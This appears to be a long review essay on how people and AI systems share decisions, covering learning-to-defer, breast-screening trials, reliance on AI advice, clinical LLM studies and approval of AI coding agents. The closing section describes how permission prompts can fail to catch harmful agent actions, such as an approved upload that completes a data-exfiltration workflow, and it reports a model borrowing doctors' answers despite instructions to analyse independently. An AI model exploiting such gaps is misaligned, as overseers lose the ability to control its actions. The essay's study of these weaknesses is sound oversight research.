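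Madras and colleagues prove that handing a person the cases the model is uncertain about is the right rule if the person's expected loss is the same for every case. The rule then needs only the model's uncertainty, because only the model's reliability varies. Otherwise, it has to estimate the error rates of both the person and the model. Accounting for the person's errors matters for fairness as well as accuracy. If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should probably hand the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

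### The routing objective

Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. It trains a predictor, which answers the cases the machine keeps, and a router, which decides which cases those are. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the objective in a form that allows for a cost of asking the person. For each case, let *M* be the machine's loss, *H* the person's loss and *c* the cost of the person's time. Let *r* be 1 if the router passes the case on and 0 if the machine keeps it. Training tries to minimise the average, over all cases, of:

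(1 − r) × M + r × (H + c)

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the expected loss is the chance of a mistake. The router should then pass a case to the person when their chance of a mistake, plus *c*, is lower than the machine's.

Suppose that for one loan application the program has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the officer a 6 percent chance. A wrong decision costs the bank 1,000 euros on average, and the officer's time costs 20 euros. The expected cost is 100 euros if the program decides and 60 + 20 = 80 euros if the officer does, so the program should pass the application on. If the officer's time cost more than 40 euros, the program should keep the application even though the officer is more accurate.

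Mozannar and Sontag show how deferral can fail when engineers train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare the two models' confidence. In their example, patients belong to two groups, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information that the model lacks. A simple model trained on all the patients probably fits neither group. If the model is trained together with the router, which decides who handles each case, the router can send the larger group to the expert while the model specializes in the smaller one. The advantage of training them together should be greatest when the model is simple or the data are limited. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for each case is the same whether or not an expert is available.

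Their training method treats "pass it on" as one more possible answer. For each past case, the model is scored on the probability it gives to the correct answer and, if the person answered correctly, on the probability it gives to passing the case on. Suppose 90 percent of a group of identical-looking applications should be approved, and the officer gets 94 percent of the group right. The ideal model's probabilities are then in the ratio 0.90 for approval, 0.10 for refusal and 0.94 for passing the application on. Passing it on has the highest probability, so the officer decides.

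### Sweden: one reader or two

Breast screening is the main real-world test of routing, because radiologists read many scans and very few show cancer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each scan, but many countries don't have enough radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the reading rules:

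- **Scores 1 to 9:** One radiologist read the scan.
- **Score 10:** Two radiologists read it, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
- **Scores 8 to 10:** The program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after a first look without the marks.
- **Highest 1 percent of risk:** Radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

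Radiologists could see the risk score of every scan in the AI group. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with counts of later cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

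| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers than those without it, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they did. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, which Lund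 University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

It is also much smaller than the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening. Some of those 76 would presumably have shown up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The number of cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue rose from 45 to 68, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. But about half of that increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more likely to become dangerous.

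By the strict definition, MASAI did not use deferral, because at least one radiologist read every scan and the program never cleared a woman on its own. The program decided how much human attention each scan received, and it gave radiologists scores and marks as advice. The trial tested the routing and the advice together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but the routing probably saved the time and the advice probably found the extra cancers. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that two readers detect 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one, so dropping the second reader should, by itself, have lowered detection.

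Their analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group gives an idea of what true deferral would involve:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If the program had cleared every scan with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings, but screening would have missed six cancers. At 50 scans an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, finding each of these cancers took a radiologist about 100 hours. At scores 8 and 9, it took about four hours per cancer. The cost *c* in the routing objective represents this trade-off, and a health service has to set it before anyone can say which rule is best.

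A cut-off chosen for one version of a program may not suit the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of a screening model gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share stayed at about 45 percent.

### Germany: tags and a safety net

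The German PRAIM study was larger but didn't assign women at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every scan, and each chose, scan by scan, whether to use AI-supported software. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of them used it, which gave 260,739 women with AI and 201,079 without.

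The AI tagged 57 percent of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be clear, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. For the remaining scans, it provided no assessment.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3 without. The safety net interrupted them 2,233 times. They accepted its suggestion 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer, although the other reader might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had tagged as normal.

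The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Cancers were therefore more common among scans read without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, and several alternative methods gave similar results. Even so, MASAI's comparison is more trustworthy because the trial was randomised.

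The AI in PRAIM only advised radiologists, who still had to decide on every scan. They read scans tagged as normal faster, with a median of 16 seconds against 30 for scans without a tag or alert. Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what true deferral might have done by assuming that nobody read the scans tagged as normal and removing any recalls and cancers that had come from them. In this scenario, detection was still 16.7 percent higher than without AI, recalls were 15 percent lower, and radiologists had 57 percent fewer scans to read.

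These figures are a good reason to run a trial of true deferral, but they hold only if radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. Screening found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women in the AI group. Without the tagged scans, the rate would have been about 16 in 1,000. Radiologists who know that cancer is more common among the scans they read may become quicker to suspect it. MASAI's designers hoped for this effect, expecting readers to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high score and to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low one.

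### Too few records of human error

Neither the MASAI cut-off nor the PRAIM tag depended on who would read the scan, so radiologists who missed many cancers received the same kinds of scans as those who missed few. A router that adapts to the reader, as Madras and colleagues intended, needs past cases with both the correct answer and that reader's own answer. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar and colleagues note that such data are expensive. They are even scarcer when each case went to only one member of a team.

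One solution is to learn about the whole team at once. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a single model to predict whether a given expert will be right about a given case. The model can use one expert's mistakes to improve its predictions for another, while still allowing for differences between them. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) needs only a few sample decisions from each expert. It uses these to predict how the expert would have answered many other cases, then trains the router on those predictions. On three datasets, the router's performance quickly came close to that of one trained on complete records. But a few samples are unlikely to include rare but serious mistakes, so a hospital would still need to check how the system handles them.

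### People who change

A router trained on past decisions relies on people staying as accurate as they were, but its own choices can change their accuracy and make its estimates wrong. In the loan example, the officer's 6 percent error rate may have been measured when easy and hard applications arrived together. If the program keeps all the easy ones, the officer may tire sooner and, over the years, lose skill. Once the officer's error rate passes 8 percent, the program should no longer pass on the application in the example, even when the penalty for using the officer's time is only 2 points.

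Researchers began to build fatigue into the rule in 2026. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate a person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with each case received. Their router therefore has to weigh the benefit of passing on a case against the person's lower accuracy on later ones, and it may keep the person fresh for harder cases. It also has to keep the person's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. It was more accurate than earlier methods when each passed the same share of cases to the person.

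Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy women fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their router learns how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session, instead of assuming a particular pattern of fatigue, and also considers whether that person's recent answers were right. They tested it on picture labelling, with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Compared with a router that ignored time, it raised the whole system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, but the smallest could have been due to chance.

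Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all information about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, although this information mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The router gets evidence of a person's current accuracy only from the cases it passes on, so if it stops sending cases to a tired officer, it can't detect that the officer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the related problem in which experts' availability changes as well as their accuracy.

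These methods deal with fatigue better than with the effect of receiving only hard cases. In the simulations by Zhang and by Mou, a person's accuracy depends on how much work they have done or on the time, not on how difficult the cases are. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may do more harm on difficult cases. Measuring the effect of receiving only hard cases would require an experiment in which real people work for weeks on the cases a router sends them.

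### Too little time, and too many possible rules

An officer may not have time for every application that is worth passing on. The router then has to rank them by how much the officer would reduce the chance of a mistake, after allowing for any cost, and pass on as many as the officer can handle. Suppose the officer has time for 20 applications a day, and the twentieth offers a reduction of 7 points. The application from the earlier example, with a reduction of 4 points, stays with the program even if the officer's time costs nothing, because the officer can prevent more mistakes by reviewing the other 20.

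Ranking becomes harder if the rule must treat all cases of the same kind alike. Suppose the officer can take 100 applications a week:

| Kind of application | Number per week | Reduction in error rate | Mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| New businesses | 60 | 10 points | 6 |
| Seasonal businesses | 50 | 9 points | 4.5 |
| Applicants who recently moved | 50 | 9 points | 4.5 |

A router that starts at the top of the ranking takes the new businesses and then has no room for either of the other groups, so it avoids six mistakes. Taking the other two groups instead would avoid nine. This is an example of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that finding the best deferral rule under a limit on human involvement can be as hard as any knapsack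 problem, and no known method solves all of those quickly. But the difficulty largely disappears if the router may split a group. Sending all 60 new businesses and a random 40 of the seasonal ones avoids 9.6 mistakes, though the bank would then have to explain to two similar applicants why a person considered only one of them.

Training the predictor and router together can be hard even without a limit on time. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar and colleagues consider the simplest version, in which the predictor and the router each divide the cases with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). They prove that when some pair of lines would make no mistakes, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than tossing a coin, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. Without deferral, a single line that separates the cases perfectly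 is easy to find if one exists.

This result is about the worst case, and real data may be much more manageable. Mozannar and colleagues offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster approximate one that did well in their tests. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops training objectives with stronger guarantees for choosing among several experts. Under such a guarantee, a perfect predictor and router, if they exist, will get the best possible score on the training objective, but a computer may not be able to find them quickly.

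The Swedish trial avoided the computational problem by using one score with ten levels, which leaves few cut-offs to compare. A hospital could test them all on its past scans in an afternoon. With this approach, it could not match cases to particular radiologists, but it would need far fewer records of their mistakes.

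## Reliance: how people use a machine's advice

With deferral, the person who decides does not see the machine's advice. Most decision-support systems do show it, so their results depend on reliance, or how much people follow the advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

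Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turn these definitions into two rates. Over-reliance is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person also gives. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person departs from. A single rate of agreement can't replace them. Suppose three loan officers decide the same 100 applications with a program that is right about 90 of them, and each officer agrees with the program 90 times:

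| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A, who overrides only the mistakes | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 100 |
| Officer B, who overrides ten at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 |
| Officer C, who overrides only good advice | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 80 |

An auditor who saw only the 90 percent agreement couldn't tell these officers apart. Agreement doesn't even show that an officer used the advice, because one who never looked at it would still agree with the program most of the time if both were usually right.

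Judging people by these two rates can be unfair, because the rates depend on how each case turned out. If a program is right 95 percent of the time and nothing in the file suggests a problem, following it is reasonable even when it is wrong. Over-reliance is a fault only if the person had some way to tell that the advice was wrong.

Trust is a belief about the machine, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish the two in their study of a child-welfare hotline, where a risk score is only one of several things a screener has to consider. A screener may believe the score and still not send an investigator, because one visited the family last week. Conversely, a loan officer who distrusts a program may follow it because overriding it requires a supervisor's signature. Researchers who inferred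 reliance from a survey of trust would therefore be wrong about both of them.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a false alarm. But people can also over-rely on a machine after checking its output carefully. If a doctor checks a machine's wrong diagnosis and is convinced by the argument for it, telling the doctor to check more carefully may not help.

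### Do people avoid algorithms or prefer them?

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict students' success on an MBA programme from their admissions data. Before choosing, participants watched the algorithm, the person, both or neither make forecasts. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

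Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found a preference for algorithms in a series of six experiments. People made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The advice was the same for everyone, but some people believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a share of the distance to it:

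(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a stranger weighs 70 kilograms, hears an estimate of 80 and settles on 75 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. In experiments, participants gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. However, professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

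These results are compatible because the experiments tested people under different conditions. Logg and colleagues' participants typically hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and could adjust their estimates part of the way towards its advice. In the aversion studies, people had often seen the algorithm make mistakes and had to accept or reject all its future forecasts. The preference for the algorithm also weakened in Logg and colleagues' experiments when the alternative was people's own judgement instead of another person's.

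A 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues supports this explanation. It let some participants adjust an algorithm's forecasts rather than accept or reject them outright. These participants were more likely to use the algorithm, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly, and they predicted better as a result. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe such people as knowingly giving up some accuracy for control.

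Meehl's warning about overrides still applies, because most adjustments to a good forecast make it worse. But an adjusted forecast may be better than the one a person would make after rejecting the algorithm. Suppose the average error is 20 points for the algorithm, 21 for adjusted forecasts and 28 for people's own forecasts. If allowing adjustments raises the share of people who use the algorithm from 40 percent to 70 percent, the overall average error falls from 24.8 points to 23.1.

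De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task helps determine which problem dominates. Researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasting, where every method makes some mistakes, and automation bias in diagnosis and cockpits, where a person could in principle find the right answer. But radiologists have erred in both directions. They gave an AI's estimates too little weight in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI made wrong suggestions.

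A more accurate machine can also make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which recruiters who used a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters who used a deliberately imperfect one.

### Explanations

People who can see why a machine gave an answer might notice when its reasons are bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that the two together might do better than either alone. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer.

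For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent when the AI's answer came with only a confidence figure and 88 percent when it also came with an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference in the other two tasks either. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

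Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5 percent better with an explanation than without. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing obvious errors made them wary.

The researchers also tried an adaptive design, which highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer as well when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy didn't improve. To benefit from doubting an answer, they also had to work out the right one themselves. Explanations written by one of the researchers didn't raise accuracy either, though people liked them. With these explanations in the adaptive design, 70 percent of participants called the AI's help with beer reviews useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

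Language models can give much longer explanations, but these don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, doctors diagnosed a case, then tried again after seeing a model's answer and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The confidence intervals are too wide to estimate the size of the effect with much precision.

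### Making people think first

People may ignore the content of an explanation because reading it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, therefore tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

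Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three designs cognitive forcing. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
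| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think removed less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. A quarter of the questions came with a wrong suggestion, so the averages imply that people in the forcing designs were slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67 percent compared with 72 percent. Whether forcing people to think is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and which mistakes do more harm.

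Buçinca and colleagues report a conflict between what worked and what people liked, but the evidence for it is mixed. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions, 2.95 against 2.64. They also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. The added time is easier to see. A loan officer who waited 30 seconds on each of 80 daily applications would lose 40 minutes a day.

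People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, but only those who enjoy thinking hard became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

### Doctors and language models

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors did hardly better with the language model GPT-4, which they could use as they liked, than without it, although the model alone far outscored them. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors took an average of 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, which was not a significant difference.

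One proposed explanation for the small benefit was that doctors lacked practice in writing instructions for the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. They used Goh's cases and scoring, and also tested whether the doctor or the model should answer first. One group pasted in the whole case and saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered without AI, pasted in the case with their answers, and then chose whether to keep or revise them.

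| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers without AI | 75% | |
| Model first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Doctor first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Model alone | 87% | |

Doctors beat the unaided score whether they consulted the model first or answered first, and neither scores nor times differed significantly between the two orders. When six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions were left out, consulting the model first was significantly faster, by 92 seconds, and led to significantly better scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first showed no advantage in this trial. At least 95 percent of doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for an AI study may be unusually keen.

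The unaided score comes from the doctor-first group's initial answers. It is a fair baseline for the model-first group because the researchers assigned the sessions at random, but a weaker one for the doctor-first group, since some doctors might have improved simply by looking at the case again. Experience may also partly explain the improvement over Goh's trial, since 32 percent of Goh's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent of Everett's.

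In the doctor-first workflow, the model had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it seems to have borrowed from them. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the model hadn't seen any doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses of a doctor from the other group only 3 percent of the time. Borrowing from the doctor's answers would make the model less likely to catch mistakes in them. Developers could prevent this by sending the model the case alone and adding the doctor's answers only after it has finished its analysis.

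After seeing the model's second opinion, doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. A good average result can therefore hide the harm from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped considerably, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice.

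Training does not fully protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Medical experience may help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, residents with more radiology training were much less prone to automation bias. But the study had only about 20 residents, and experience only reduced the damage in the 2023 mammography experiment.

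Most of these studies gave doctors a finished written case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, a voice-based assistant instead made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. This is closer to practice, but it makes the order of work harder to control. A suggestion made during a consultation can influence which questions the doctor asks next, and therefore what evidence the doctor has for judging that suggestion.

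### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes decision support that makes no recommendation. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence because a recommendation draws attention to one option before the person has considered others. He intends this for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about.

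Le and colleagues built such a system for estimating whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. It calculates a weight of evidence for each feature of a house:

log [P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | all other hypotheses)]

Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20 percent of the others. Excellent construction is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. Weights are positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. Participants could see the evidence on all three price ranges and had to weigh it themselves.

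The experiment compared this design with two others, one that showed a recommendation and the evidence for it, and one that showed only the evidence. Each of the 302 participants judged 12 houses, and the researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
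| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence on every option reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7, without significantly increasing the time they took. Two of the designs hid the recommendation, so their rates measure agreement with an answer that participants never saw. These rates still show how often people made the same mistakes as the model.

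The result depends heavily on the model being wrong half the time. If both rates stayed the same, the 7-point loss would apply whenever the model was right and the 21-point gain whenever it was wrong. The two would balance if the model were right 76 percent of the time. If it were right more often than that, people would make more correct decisions with the recommendation. The true balance point is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price range can still choose another wrong one. People might also change how much they rely on a model as they learn how good it is.

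Showing the evidence can't help much when the evidence is misleading. For one expensive house, everything the system showed supported a medium price. A separate group used this design and explained their choices, and all of them got that house's price wrong.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a stated theme connected some of the 16 words in a puzzle. The simulated AI was right 70 percent of the time. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they got only a recommendation, and they were no more accurate.

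The designs did affect how much evidence people required before saying that a theme was present. Every design with a recommendation lowered this threshold compared with no AI, and adding an explanation lowered it most. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold was no different.

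The threshold for deciding that something is present matters even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose two forensic analysts each examine 100 files, half of which match a suspect. One misses 15 matches and reports 5 false ones, while the other misses 5 and reports 15 false ones. Both are right about 80 files, but the second analyst accuses three times as many innocent people. For this reason, Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a hidden bias. However, people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the AI's recommendations moved people towards a neutral threshold. In cancer screening, where a missed case may do more harm than a false alarm, the same change could be an improvement.

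Clinicians made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI in a test that was close to Miller's idea but put them under time pressure. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, had 35 clinicians decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display summarising the patient's information didn't significantly improve their decisions. With a recommendation added, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The two displays didn't differ significantly from each other, and neither slowed the clinicians down.

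It is unclear how much of this gain came from the recommendations, because they appeared only at the end. In about a third of the decisions, clinicians had already answered and moved on to the next patient by then. When clinicians with a wrong answer did see a correct recommendation, they kept their answer 51 times and switched to the right one only 15 times. Incorrect recommendations did little visible harm, since clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice.

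The clinicians preferred having information and recommendations to having no AI, though only 18 said they took the recommendations into account, and 12 said they ignored them. One emergency doctor valued disagreement from the AI, even when the AI was wrong, because it forced them to stop and think. Others worried about the legal consequences of overriding the AI. Miller had found that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster to Prudence, but those people were choosing between hypothetical friends, while these clinicians had to choose a treatment within a time limit.

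### A faulty score in Allegheny County

In the experiments, researchers planted the machine's mistakes, but De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real ones caused by a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, hotline workers there saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. Families with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home also received a "mandatory" flag, which meant a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For over a year, the program miscalculated some scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores.

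The workers used the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 percent of the families who would have qualified for the flag, compared with 71 percent afterwards. But they were especially good at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Workers were about as likely to investigate a family that should have had the flag when its displayed score was low as when it was high.

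The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families in that range, more than half of those with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others. These outcomes are better evidence than the corrected score alone, which is also only a prediction, but they cover only the families workers chose to investigate.

Workers corrected scores that were too high much less reliably. They overrode 43 percent of the mistaken flags, even though this required a supervisor's approval, and investigated the other 57 percent of those families. By comparison, they investigated 66 percent of all flagged families. Many of the families flagged by mistake probably had correct scores only slightly below the cut-off, since most displayed scores were close to the correct ones.

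The workers could correct the effects of the software fault without noticing the fault itself. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the faulty calculation. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts mattered, but their study couldn't separate the two effects or show whether workers hired later would do as well. They also couldn't say whether an explanation of each score would have helped. It might have exposed the false zeros, or led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

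## Delegation: people who approve the work of AI agents

The hotline workers in Allegheny County judged one score at a time and had heard the call themselves. Someone who hands a long task to an AI agent has far more to judge, often with less information. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop refund too little tax, the agent may read forty files, change three of them, install a package, run the tests and delete an old test database. The programmer sets the goal and can then approve steps, interrupt the work or review the result.

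Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session the user gave about four instructions. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but about 20 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. A language model classified the decisions, so these percentages are rough.

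### The permission prompt

Permission prompts let the user approve or reject some of an agent's actions during a long task. When the agent proposes an action, such as running a command, the software around it checks the action against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or waits for the user's answer. The user can often approve that type of action for the rest of the session instead of just once. If the user refuses, the agent may try another way.

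OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* distinguishes two settings that determine how often the user sees an approval prompt. The sandbox sets technical limits on where the agent can write files and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent has to ask, such as before acting outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode asks the user for approval before most file edits, commands and network use.

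Asking a person to approve an agent's action is of little use if the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information is sometimes missing from the action itself. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a folder and asks ten steps later to upload that folder. The upload prompt shows the folder's name, but the reason to refuse is in the copying step, which the user has already approved.

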